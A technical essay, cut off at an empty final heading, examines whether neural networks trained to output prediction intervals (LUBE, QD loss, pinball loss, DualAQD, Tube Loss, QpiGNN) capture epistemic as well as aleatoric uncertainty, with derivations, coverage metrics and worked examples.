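# Whether neural networks trained to output prediction intervals capture epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty

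## Prediction intervals and the two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain a new observed outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces an early version to Fisher in 1935 and the name to Proschan in 1953. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the practical use of these intervals with a machine predicted to fail in 60 days. That prediction alone may not be enough to schedule a repair, but a range of 45 to 65 days at 99% probability is.

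Most neural networks for numerical prediction output a single number. Since 2011, when a method called lower-upper-bound estimation (LUBE) appeared, researchers have also trained networks to output the lower and upper bounds of an interval for each input. A wide interval might mean that outcomes at that input vary a lot, or that the training data contained little useful information about that input. Pearce and colleagues wrote that LUBE accounts only for the variation in outcomes. Whether they were right depends partly on how "accounts for" is defined.

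### Noise and ignorance

Regression is the task of predicting a number y from an input x. The usual starting assumption is

y = f(x) + ε

where f is a fixed but unknown function and ε is random noise that averages zero. The size of the noise may change with x. A network trained on examples of x and y produces an estimate of f, written f̂.

Someone who knew f exactly would still not know the next ε. This aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, is the spread of outcomes that remains at a given input however much data anyone collects with the same measurements. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Repeated readings differ. Averaging many of them may give a precise estimate of the table's length, but the next reading will be as noisy as the first.

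Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about f itself, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary, which would not help predict the coin flip.

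In the simple case the two kinds add up. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* (1996), split the error of a prediction into two parts:

y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

The noise in a new outcome has nothing to do with the data that produced f̂, so the two parts are independent and their variances sum:

total variance = model variance + noise variance

However, an interval's width scales with the standard deviation, and standard deviations do not add. If the typical error in f̂ is half the size of the noise, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12 times the noise alone, so a fair amount of epistemic uncertainty can add little width.

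The two quantities can be independent and still be related in size. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, points out that noisy training data make f̂ worse, so reducing the noise indirectly reduces the epistemic part too.

### Where the ignorance comes from

The first source is a model that cannot fit f, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, which stays wrong however much data there is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that this is mostly not a concern for deep networks, because they can approximate nearly any function, but that seems too generous. Heskes observed that networks trained on a finite number of examples tend to oversmooth a sharp peak. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), which argues that existing measures of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, makes the more general point that a network may be able to represent f and still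 miss it systematically, because the methods that stop it from memorising noise also pull it away from f. This systematic error is a bias and does not show up as variance, so the sum above leaves it out. Pearce and colleagues report that work on neural networks generally ignores it.

A second source of uncertainty is that the training data are only one sample from the population. Another sample would have produced a different f̂.

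The third is randomness in training. A network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so two training runs on identical data produce different networks. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, found that bootstrap methods, which retrain the network on resampled copies of the data, estimated its errors best, partly because they captured the effect of the starting weights. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, separate this effect from sampling error. Averaging M networks divides the variance from training randomness by M but doesn't change the sampling variance, because all M networks learned from the same data.

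### Intervals for an outcome and intervals for f

A confidence interval is a range for f(x), and a prediction interval is a range for y. Sluijterman and colleagues define both by imagining endless repetitions of the whole experiment, including drawing the data, training the network and computing the bounds. In 95% of the repetitions, a 95% confidence interval contains f(x) and a 95% prediction interval contains a new outcome y.

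Confidence intervals and prediction intervals behave very differently as data accumulate. After thousands of rolls of a fair die, the confidence interval for the average roll is a very narrow range around 3.5, while the prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about 1 to 6.

Treating confidence intervals as prediction intervals can result in coverage far below the intended level. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared ways of building 90% intervals for the strength of steel. One method based its intervals on the spread of a bootstrap ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. These intervals covered 65% of the test outcomes. The models' disagreement about the mean did not measure the scatter of outcomes around it, so the method had in effect produced confidence intervals,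 which the paper evaluated as prediction intervals.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Papers often call it prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) and report it with the mean width of the intervals (MPIW). Both numbers are needed because making every interval very wide can raise coverage. But wide intervals do not guarantee high coverage. In the steel study, uncorrected quantile regression, which estimates the bounds directly, gave the widest intervals but covered only 76.5% of outcomes.

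Even coverage and mean width together can be gamed. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that a procedure can return an empty interval at random some of the time, return a more cautious interval otherwise, and still meet its coverage target. If the more cautious intervals are only slightly wider, this reduces the mean width without making the predictions more informative.

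A more basic problem is that averages can hide differences between inputs. Marginal coverage is averaged over all inputs drawn from one distribution, while conditional coverage is measured at a particular input or within a particular group of inputs. Intervals that contain every outcome for half of the inputs and 80% for the other half have a marginal coverage of 90%, which describes neither half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient cares about how reliable a test is in her own case, not on average. Marginal coverage may also change when the mix of inputs does, whereas *CLEAR* (2025) explains that conditional coverage stays the same, provided that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged.

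*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates a known result about methods that guarantee conditional coverage at every input without assuming anything about the data. When the inputs are continuous, such methods must return prediction sets of infinite size.

### An interval from four observations

Suppose, for example, that outcomes at one input follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation s and an unknown mean, and that a forecaster has observed four outcomes. The natural estimate of the mean is their average, which has an error variance of s²/4.

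A forecaster who treats that average as the true mean will report the average plus or minus 1.96s. This allows for the noise and nothing else. But the gap between the average and a fifth outcome has variance s² + s²/4 = 1.25s², and so a standard deviation of 1.118s. A half-width of 1.96s therefore spans 1.96/1.118 = 1.753 standard deviations on either side, and a normal variable stays within that range 92.0% of the time. To cover 95%, the half-width has to be 1.96 × 1.118s, or 2.19s. (The 95% confidence interval for the mean is plus or minus 0.98s. It would catch the fifth outcome about 62% of the time.)

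The gap closes quickly with more data:

| Observations | Coverage of ±1.96s | Half-width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 2.77s |
| 4 | 92.0% | 2.19s |
| 10 | 93.8% | 2.06s |
| 100 | 94.9% | 1.97s |

The shortfall is roughly 11.5 percentage points divided by the number of observations n. Tian and colleagues give the general rule that, under standard regularity conditions, intervals that plug in an estimate as if it were the true value have a coverage error of order 1/n.

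The example understates the forecaster's difficulty in two ways. First, it treats s as known. If s is estimated from the same four observations, the half-width needed for 95% coverage rises to about 3.56 times the estimate. Pearce and colleagues remark that uncertainty about the noise level is generally not considered. Second, the 92% is an average over all possible samples. About one in twenty samples of four observations has an average at least s away from the true mean, and for those samples ±1.96s covers at most 83% of new outcomes.

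For a neural network, the relevant n is closer to the number of training examples that are informative about f near a given input than to the size of the training set. A network trained on a million examples may have only four near an unusual input, or none. Because such inputs are rare, coverage at them can be very poor with little effect on marginal coverage.

### What happens when someone measures another input

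Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term ε may exist only because the inputs x omit a minor explanatory variable. In a model without that variable, its effect appears as noise.

Suppose that, in the example with four observations and s = 1, an unrecorded factor raises or lowers each outcome by 0.5 with equal probability. For a model that doesn't include the factor, the noise variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the factor raised two of the four observations and lowered the other two, its effects cancel in their average, which has an error variance of 0.25, so the total is 1.5. If the factor is then recorded, the noise variance drops to 1, but each group's mean is based on only two observations and has an error variance of 0.5. The total is still 1.5, but 0.25 of it has moved from aleatoric to epistemic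 uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same trade-off in general terms. Extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model is harder to fit. They quote the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who consider the two concepts unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". So any claim that an interval captures one kind or the other assumes a fixed list of inputs.

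Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" also requires care, because more data from the same source does not always reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one type of input, where outcomes are coin flips, while the outcome at a second type of input is a fixed but unknown bit. Uncertainty about that bit is plainly epistemic, but only an example of the second type would reduce it, however many of the first type are added. The definition of epistemic uncertainty therefore has to allow for data from other sources, or else uncertainty about every region that the training set misses would count as noise.

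### Three tests

"Captures epistemic uncertainty" can mean at least three things, and an interval may pass one test and fail another.

The coverage test is the weakest. It checks whether, on new cases that resemble the training data, the interval contains the stated share of outcomes even though f̂ is imperfect. With four observations, ±2.19s passes and ±1.96s fails. Extra width from any cause can make an interval pass, so a pass does not show that anything in the network tracks epistemic uncertainty.

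A method passes the location test if its intervals widen where epistemic uncertainty is higher. Padding every interval by the same amount can correct marginal coverage, but it fails this test because it adds as much width where data are plentiful as where there are none.

Separation is the most demanding requirement. It requires the interval to show how much of its width comes from epistemic uncertainty. The same interval, ±2.19s, is correct both for four observations with noise standard deviation s and for unlimited observations with noise standard deviation 1.118s. More data would eventually narrow the interval to ±1.96s in the first case but would not change it in the second.

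A 1996 experiment by Heskes compared prediction intervals with and without epistemic uncertainty. It used 50 training points between −1 and 1, sparse near the middle, and 25 small networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. One set of intervals combined the disagreement among the networks with a noise estimate based on points that each network had not trained on. A simpler set ignored the disagreement and estimated the noise from the training points. The target coverage was 68%. The first set covered 65% of 1,000 test points, and the simpler set covered 58%.

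Heskes attributed most of the seven-point difference to the better noise estimate rather than to the allowance for ignorance. The allowance mattered beyond the range of the training data, where the fuller intervals kept widening while the simpler ones stayed roughly constant. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from one synthetic problem with one training set, but the difference in shape follows from how the two methods work.

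Heskes also suggested reading a wide interval as a sign that the input lies where training data are scarce. That reading requires separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which the bounds alone do not do. In the same synthetic problem, the true noise variance ranges from 0.005 to 0.025, enough to more than double the width of an interval that reflects only aleatoric uncertainty.

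## How a network is trained to output a lower and an upper bound

Before 2011, most neural network methods produced a point prediction first and then built an interval around it. *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2011) compared the four leading methods of this kind. Heskes used one of them, the bootstrap method, in the 1996 experiment. Mean-variance estimation trains a network to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each input, and the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The delta method treats the network as roughly linear around its fitted weights and calculates how errors in the weights affect the prediction. The Bayesian method replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution.

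*Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri, 2024) points out that the delta and Bayesian methods need large matrices of derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and that mean-variance estimation tends to do badly when outcomes are not normally distributed. Prices are an example of such outcomes. *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (Su, Ting and Ansel, 2018) used data on 634,328 sales of internet domain names, with a median price of $1,000, a mean of $1,971 and a standard deviation of $3,380. A 95% interval for all the sales together, based on a normal distribution, would start at about minus $4,650.

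### The LUBE loss

Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, did without the point prediction. Their network has two outputs, one for each bound. The obstacle is that training data contain outcomes but no correct bounds for the network to imitate. LUBE therefore scores all the intervals together, by their coverage and mean width on the training set:

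LUBE loss = (MPIW / r) × [1 + γ · exp(η · (target coverage − PICP))]

The first factor is the mean width as a fraction of r, the range of the outcomes. The switch γ equals 1 when coverage is below the target and 0 otherwise. The user-chosen constant η determines how fast the penalty grows. With a 95% target and η = 50, the bracket equals 1 if coverage is at least 95%. It jumps to 2 just below the target and reaches about 3.7 at 93% coverage, 13 at 90% and 149 at 85%. Pearce and colleagues print a version without the switch, in which the bracket equals 2 once coverage meets the target. The formula does not depend on how much training data lies near an input, which matters for the argument that such a network learns only noise.

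Multiplication keeps the width and the penalty on the same scale, an advantage that Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. But a width of zero cancels any finite penalty. If every interval shrinks to a single point, coverage is zero and the bracket is about 4 × 10²⁰, but the product is still zero. Widths cannot be negative, so no other solution can have a lower loss.

How easily training reaches the zero-width solution depends on η. Intervals with full coverage and a mean width of 30% of the range have a loss of 0.3. With η = 50, intervals that contain none of the targets have a lower loss only if their mean width is below about one part in 10²¹ of the range. With η = 5, the bracket never exceeds 117, and a mean width of 0.26% of the range is enough. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally produced the zero-width solution.

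The loss can also reward the trick mentioned earlier of returning an empty interval at random some of the time. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, imagined outcomes between 0 and 1 that cluster near the two ends. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a LUBE score of 0.966. A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can issue the whole range 90% of the time and an empty interval 10% of the time. Coverage is still 90%, and the score improves to 0.9. A network's output is a fixed function of its input, so it cannot vary at random, but an input feature unrelated to the outcome would have the same effect. Even without randomness, the score does not favour the central interval, because the range from 0 to 0.964 also covers 90% and is slightly shorter. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014),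 in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, responded by analysing how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussing alternatives.

### Why LUBE used simulated annealing

The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Khosravi and colleagues believed that this was impossible for their loss, which they described as nonlinear, complex and non-differentiable. They instead used simulated annealing, which requires only the value of the loss. It makes a random change to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. It also sometimes keeps a change that raises the loss, but less often as training goes on.

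Later users of LUBE tried other searches of this kind. *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural-Network Based Pain Intensity Estimation* (2023) lists a combination of particle swarms and gravitational search, used for landslides, and an artificial bee colony, used for wind power. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri object that such searches are not guaranteed to find even a local minimum of the loss. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) found that training with the available cost functions did not always converge, and that when it did, the intervals were not always optimal.

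Pearce and colleagues considered the case against gradient descent weak, because ordinary squared error is also nonlinear and software can differentiate complex functions automatically. They granted that coverage, being a count, has no derivative at the points where it jumps, but common network components also lack a derivative at isolated points. The more serious problem is that the gradient of coverage is zero almost everywhere, as Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) note in *Tube Loss*. Moving a bound slightly usually leaves the number of captured points unchanged, so the gradient gives no information about coverage.

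### Deriving the QD loss

The quality-driven loss keeps LUBE's two aims and derives the coverage penalty from a probability model. Let the target coverage be 1 − α, and let c be the number of outcomes captured in a batch of n. Pearce and colleagues assume that each interval captures its outcome with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. Then c follows a binomial distribution:

P(c) = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] × (1 − α)^c × α^(n − c)

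The factorials are awkward to compute. For large n, however, the binomial is close to a normal distribution with mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). The negative logarithm of the normal density is, apart from a constant,

(n(1 − α) − c)² / (2nα(1 − α)) = [n / (2α(1 − α))] × ((1 − α) − PICP)²

because c = n × PICP. Minimising this expression makes the observed count as probable as possible under the model.

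Two changes follow. The squared term treats too much coverage as being as bad as too little, so Pearce and colleagues apply it only when coverage falls short. They also replace the mean width by the mean width of the intervals that captured their outcomes (MPIW_capt), since an interval that has already missed should gain nothing by shrinking further. A constant λ, which absorbs the factor of one half, sets the balance:

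QD loss = MPIW_capt + λ × [n / (α(1 − α))] × max(0, (1 − α) − PICP)²

For most of their datasets, Pearce and colleagues used a batch size of 100, a 95% target and λ = 15. With these settings, coverage of 94% adds about 3 to the loss and coverage of 90% adds about 79. They scaled the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1, so typical interval widths were between 0.2 and 2.5. The penalty for low coverage is therefore larger than the typical width term whenever a batch misses the target. Because the formula already includes the batch size n and α, which sets the target, λ should not need adjusting when either changes.

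Adding the terms instead of multiplying them closes LUBE's loopholes, at least in the cases above. Zero-width intervals now incur the full coverage penalty. The forecaster who alternates between the whole range and empty intervals gets a captured width of 1, because the empty ones no longer lower the average, and 1 is worse than 0.966.

Because the penalty is one-sided, training pushes coverage on the training data somewhat above the target. Coverage varies from batch to batch by chance, so even perfectly calibrated intervals sometimes fall short. Batches below the target add to the loss, but batches above it don't reduce the loss. When expected coverage exactly equals the target, the average penalty is about λ/2, whatever the batch size. The push is greater in small batches, where coverage varies more.

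The derivation also depends on how a batch is drawn and how large it is. Pearce and colleagues note that independence may fail for data points close together, but they expect it to hold well enough in a randomly drawn batch. They consider the normal approximation a mild assumption for batches of more than about 50 points.

### Ten points and one weight

Pearce and colleagues use a small example to show what gradient descent does with this loss. The training data are ten evenly spaced outcomes, all at the input x = 1. The network has no hidden layer, and its upper and lower bounds are w₁x and w₂x. Only w₁ is learned, with w₂ fixed at 0.15. The target coverage is 80%, and the best value of w₁ is 0.9. This is consistent with outcomes of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, because the interval from 0.15 to 0.9 would contain exactly eight of them.

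At w₁ = 0.9 the loss equals the width, 0.75. Just below 0.9 the interval captures only seven points and the loss jumps by 0.625λ, so the global minimum is at 0.9, as it should be. But the slope is exactly 1 on both sides of the jump, because a small decrease in w₁ reduces the width by the same amount and doesn't change the number of points captured. Gradient descent uses only the slope, so starting from 1.2 it lowers w₁ past 0.9 and keeps going despite the higher loss.

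The repair is to replace the yes-or-no count by a smooth one. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises gradually from 0 to 1. Pearce and colleagues count each outcome as captured to the degree

k_soft = σ(s(y − lower bound)) × σ(s(upper bound − y))

where a large s makes the rise steep. An outcome exactly on the upper bound now counts as half captured, and raising the bound slightly increases its contribution. In the toy problem with s = 160 and λ = 1, the coverage term at w₁ = 0.9 pushes the bound upwards 25 times as strongly as the width term pushes it down. The two balance at about 0.92, close to the correct answer.

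Whether training reaches that point depends on the settings. Suppose w₁ starts at 0.85, midway between two outcomes. With s = 160, both outcomes are so far from the bound, relative to the sigmoid's width, that the upward push is only 0.13λ, while the downward push is 1. With λ = 1, the bound sinks to about 0.83 and stays there, capturing seven points instead of eight. With λ = 15, it climbs to about 0.92. A gentler sigmoid also keeps the bound from getting stuck, but makes the result less accurate. With s = 40 and λ = 1, the minimum moves to about 0.94, because outcomes outside the interval count as partly inside.

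Pearce and colleagues also compared gradient descent with particle swarm optimisation on 200 points with noise that varied with x, giving the swarm five times the computing budget. On data with normal noise, both methods gave the QD network 91% coverage against a target of 95%, with mean widths of 0.97 for gradient descent and 1.07 for the swarm. Gradient descent also worked for a LUBE loss softened in the same way, so the obstacle had been the hard count rather than the LUBE formula as a whole. Pearce and colleagues described the results of the QD and LUBE losses as comparable and had not expected a large difference.

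Su and colleagues found another way to keep the count of covered outcomes out of the loss. Their method, expanded interval minimization, stretches or shrinks all the intervals in a batch by a common factor until exactly the target share of outcomes is inside, then uses the total width after rescaling as the loss. The factor depends smoothly on the bounds, so gradient descent can minimize this loss. Shrinking every interval toward zero width doesn't lower the loss, because halving the widths doubles the factor. On the domain sales and a set of 515,345 songs, the next best method's intervals were at least 1.26 times as wide as this method's at a 70% target, but the ratio fell to 1.06 at 90%.

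### The pinball loss

Quantile regression is older than LUBE and avoids counting altogether. It estimates the value q below which a chosen share τ of outcomes falls, using an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 for an outcome 10 units above the estimate q and 1 for an outcome 10 units below it. Raising q by a small step reduces the loss by τ per unit for every outcome above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for every outcome below. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, so the expected loss is smallest at that quantile. A 95% interval needs two such estimates, usually at τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.975.

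In the ten-point problem, the interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles captures the required eight outcomes. Unlike the hard QD loss, the pinball loss has a useful slope wherever the bound starts. Every outcome contributes to that slope, however far it is from the bound, so no sigmoid is needed.

The two pinball losses also combine into a score for the interval as a whole. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri note that they are equivalent to the Winkler score, which for a target of 1 − α is

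width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The Winkler score penalizes an outcome one unit outside a 95% interval as much as 40 units of extra width. It measures how far outcomes fall outside the interval, whereas LUBE and QD count how many do. Pinson and Tastu recommended scores of this type because forecasters cannot improve them by issuing worse forecasts. Lower scores are better, and in their example the correct intervals average about 0.98, while the mixture of full and empty intervals averages about 1.65.

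Quantile regression has two practical weaknesses. The lower estimate can end up above the upper one, because nothing ties the two together. The usual choice of equal tails also does not give the narrowest interval when outcomes are skewed, and Su and colleagues had to search over pairs of quantile levels to find good ones. Anand and colleagues stress how much computation such a search takes when each bound requires its own training run, though Su and colleagues got both quantiles from a single network.

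### Two companion networks

A network that outputs only bounds gives no point prediction except the midpoint of the interval, which may be a poor one. *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) describes a method called DualAQD that uses two networks. The first learns point predictions by minimising squared error. The second starts with the first network's weights in every layer but the last, and learns the bounds.

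They also object that if no interval in a batch captures its outcome, as may happen early in training, QD's captured width is zero and the intervals can get stuck capturing nothing. In principle the softened count should free them, but with s = 160 and outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gradient from an outcome 0.1 outside a bound is less than a millionth of the gradient from an outcome on the bound. The objection is therefore reasonable when intervals start far from the data.

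DualAQD replaces captured width with the average of |upper − y| + |y − lower|. The sum equals the interval's width if the outcome y is inside the interval, and the width plus twice the distance to the nearer bound if y is outside. In Morales and Sheppard's example, an outcome of 24 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.2 give a penalty of 47.7, while the captured width is zero.

On its own this term would draw both bounds towards the median, so a second term keeps them apart. Let ξ be the largest error of the point predictions in the batch, and let d_u and d_l be the average distances from the outcomes to the upper and lower bounds. The full loss is

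average of (|upper − y| + |y − lower|) + λ × [exp(ξ − d_u) + exp(ξ − d_l)]

According to Morales and Sheppard, the second term encourages margins larger than the worst error, which would capture every point. But d_u and d_l are averages, so a batch can satisfy that condition and still contain points outside their intervals. The value of λ controls coverage. It rises after each pass through the training data if coverage is below the target and falls if coverage is above it.

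DualAQD's loss is closely related to the pinball loss, as its slopes show. The first term pushes the upper bound down for each outcome below it and up with equal strength for each outcome above it. The second term adds an upward push of λ · exp(ξ − d_u), the same for every point in the batch. The bound settles where the share of outcomes below it exceeds the share above it by the size of that added push. If the added push is 0.95, the bound settles at the 97.5% quantile. In effect, DualAQD adjusts the quantile level during training until the intervals reach the target coverage.

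Because the largest error in a batch affects all its intervals, one noisy point would widen the intervals of less noisy points in the same batch. Morales and Sheppard therefore sort the training data by interval width after each pass, so that each batch contains points with similar widths.

### Tube Loss

Anand and colleagues extend the pinball loss to two bounds at once. Their loss divides the outcomes into those outside the interval and those inside, and splits the inside by a line at r × upper + (1 − r) × lower:

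- (1 − α) × distance to the nearer bound, if the outcome is outside
- α × distance to the upper bound, if it is inside and above the line
- α × distance to the lower bound, if it is inside and below the line

Each outcome therefore pulls on only one bound. An outcome outside the interval pulls that bound outwards with strength 1 − α, and an outcome inside pulls it inwards with strength α. The upper bound stops moving when the ratio of outcomes above it to outcomes between it and the line is α/(1 − α). The same holds for the lower bound, so a share α of all outcomes ends up outside the interval. Anand and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target as the training set grows, under conditions that include independent data and a sufficiently regular class of functions. Their result concerns marginal coverage, and they note that it does not guarantee the right coverage at each input.

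The setting r moves the interval up or down, and r = 0.5 makes it central. When the noise is skewed, a different r places the interval where outcomes are denser. In one experiment, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the mean width by about 22% without losing coverage. An optional term, δ times the width, narrows the intervals further if coverage on validation data is higher than needed.

Anand and colleagues compared Tube Loss directly with QD on data with noise uniform between −1 and 1. They report 95% coverage with a mean width of 1.78 for Tube Loss, against 98% and 2.17 for QD. But an interval of width w can capture at most a share w/2 of such noise, so a mean width of 1.78 allows at most 89% coverage on new data. Either the test sample was very favorable by chance or the coverage and width figures for Tube Loss come from different conditions. The benchmark results are better evidence. On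 twelve datasets with a 90% target, they count Tube Loss as best on nine and quantile regression as best on three. One of the nine Tube Loss results, on a yacht dataset, does not meet their own criterion, since Tube Loss covered only 89.3% there while quantile regression exceeded the target with intervals twice as wide.

### More recent direct methods

Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri's loss penalises the average of the largest widths more heavily than the rest. They were motivated by power systems, where operators plan reserves for the worst case, so a few very wide intervals can raise costs at all times. The loss reduces those costs while keeping marginal coverage on target, but it discourages wide intervals whether the width reflects aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

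Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, train intervals for data points that form a network, such as people with links between them. A graph neural network computes each point's representation partly from those of its neighbours, which tends to make the intervals of neighbouring points too similar. Their method, QpiGNN, has one output for the centre of the interval and another for its half-width. The second output is always positive, so the bounds cannot cross. The loss has three terms:

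(PICP − target)² + average distance of misses + λ_width × average width

Park and colleagues call the method quantile-free because the user supplies no quantile level. However, the last two terms are the Winkler score in another form. Taken alone, they are smallest when the bounds are at the λ_width and 1 − λ_width quantiles, so λ_width = 0.05 corresponds to a 90% interval. If the first term uses an ordinary count, it has no useful slope, for the same reason as in the ten-point problem, and λ_width acts as a quantile level. Across 19 benchmarks, Park and colleagues report coverage 22% higher on average than that of competing methods, and intervals 50% narrower.

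### What has to be tuned

The methods differ in how much they leave to the user:

| Method | What training minimises | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| LUBE | Mean width multiplied by a penalty for low coverage | η; schedule of the random search |
| QD | Captured width plus squared shortfall in coverage | λ, s, batch size |
| Expanded interval minimization | Width after rescaling to exact coverage | Batch size; smoothing of the rescaling factor |
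| Two pinball losses | Width plus weighted distance of misses | The two quantile levels |
| DualAQD | Distances from outcomes to bounds plus a margin penalty | Step size for adjusting λ |
| Tube Loss | Weighted distance from each outcome to one bound | r, δ |
| QpiGNN | Squared coverage error, distance of misses and width | λ_width |

All the methods trained by gradient descent also need a learning rate and a stopping point. QD seems to be the most delicate to train. Pearce and colleagues kept s at 160 but varied λ from 4 to 40 across datasets, and described training as fragile. Anand and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on s, and that training deep networks with QD often failed with undefined loss values. One possible cause is that the captured width becomes zero divided by zero when a batch contains no captured outcomes. Morales and Sheppard add a small constant to the denominator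 to prevent this.

Morales and Sheppard found QD highly sensitive to its balancing coefficient. Coverage was below 40% with the coefficient at 0.021, and the intervals were far too wide at 0.02105. But they trained the QD networks in batches of 16, well under the size for which Pearce and colleagues had justified the loss. A single miss in a batch of 16 lowers coverage to 93.75%, so a network with a 95% target can avoid the penalty only by capturing every point. They also sorted the batches by width for all the methods, whereas the QD derivation assumes random batches. They say that sorting either helped the other methods or made no significant difference, but they do not report a similar check on batch size, so some of the instability may be due to their set-up rather than the loss.

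## The argument that such a network learns only data noise

Researchers disagree about what the width of a LUBE interval represents. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, by a group that included Khosravi and Nahavandi, splits the variance of an outcome into inherent randomness and a "subjective" part that precise modelling could capture, and says that "an interval forecast with a certain probability of coverage expresses both uncertainties". *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural-Network Based Pain Intensity Estimation* criticises earlier pain research for disregarding uncertainty in the data, the model or both. It starts from the same sum of two variances and prefers a QD-type loss because that loss gives the narrowest intervals. But neither coverage nor mean width can show which variance an interval reflects. In *Neural network-based uncertainty quantification*, Kabir, Khosravi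 and colleagues (2018) count prediction intervals among the most widely used techniques for quantifying uncertainty in general.

Pearce and colleagues wrote that LUBE and QD "only estimate data noise variance", and that earlier work appeared to assume that the intervals accounted for both kinds of uncertainty. Others share their view of related methods. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, use the width of a quantile interval to estimate only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train a separate set of functions to output zero on every training example, so that a non-zero output indicates an unfamiliar input. Anand and colleagues write that interval methods typically aim to capture data uncertainty, and that even good intervals may be subject to substantial model uncertainty. *CLEAR* makes the same criticism of most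 conformal methods, which adjust intervals using held-out data.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "a certain probability of coverage". An interval that contains 95% of new outcomes has to allow for the error in f̂ as well as the noise, so in that sense it expresses both uncertainties by definition. But LUBE enforces coverage on the training data, and *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* itself reports that trained networks often miss the target on test data. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the intervals produced by training express both uncertainties.

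### Three premises

Pearce and colleagues support their claim with an example rather than a proof. Their one-weight network, trained only at x = 1, would put its upper bound at 1.8 for x = 2, "with little basis". A general argument needs three premises:

1. Training pushes the network towards the minimiser of the expected loss, meaning the bounds with the lowest average loss over the whole population.
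2. At each input, the minimiser depends only on the distribution of outcomes at that input.
3. That distribution contains noise and no ignorance.

If all three hold, training pushes the network towards intervals whose width reflects noise alone.

For the pinball loss, calculus proves the second premise. Let F(q) be the probability that an outcome at a given input is at or below q. The expected loss at that input is

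τ ∫_{y>q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y≤q} (q − y) dF(y)

Changing q also moves the boundary between the two integrals, but this adds nothing to the derivative because y − q is zero at the boundary. Differentiating, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz obtain

(1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The derivative is negative below the τ quantile and positive above it, so the expected loss is smallest there.

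The loss over the whole population is an average of these expected losses, weighted by how often each input occurs. A flexible enough network can choose its bounds at one input without affecting the others, so it can minimise each term separately. The weights do not affect the best bounds, because multiplying a function by a positive number does not move its minimum. Two inputs with the same noise therefore have the same best width, even if one appears a million times in the training data and the other five times.

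As for the third premise, outcomes at x are distributed as f(x) + ε. Since f(x) is a fixed number, all the spread comes from ε. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the best central 95% interval is f(x) ± 1.96s, which is the interval someone who knew f exactly would report.

### When the premises fail

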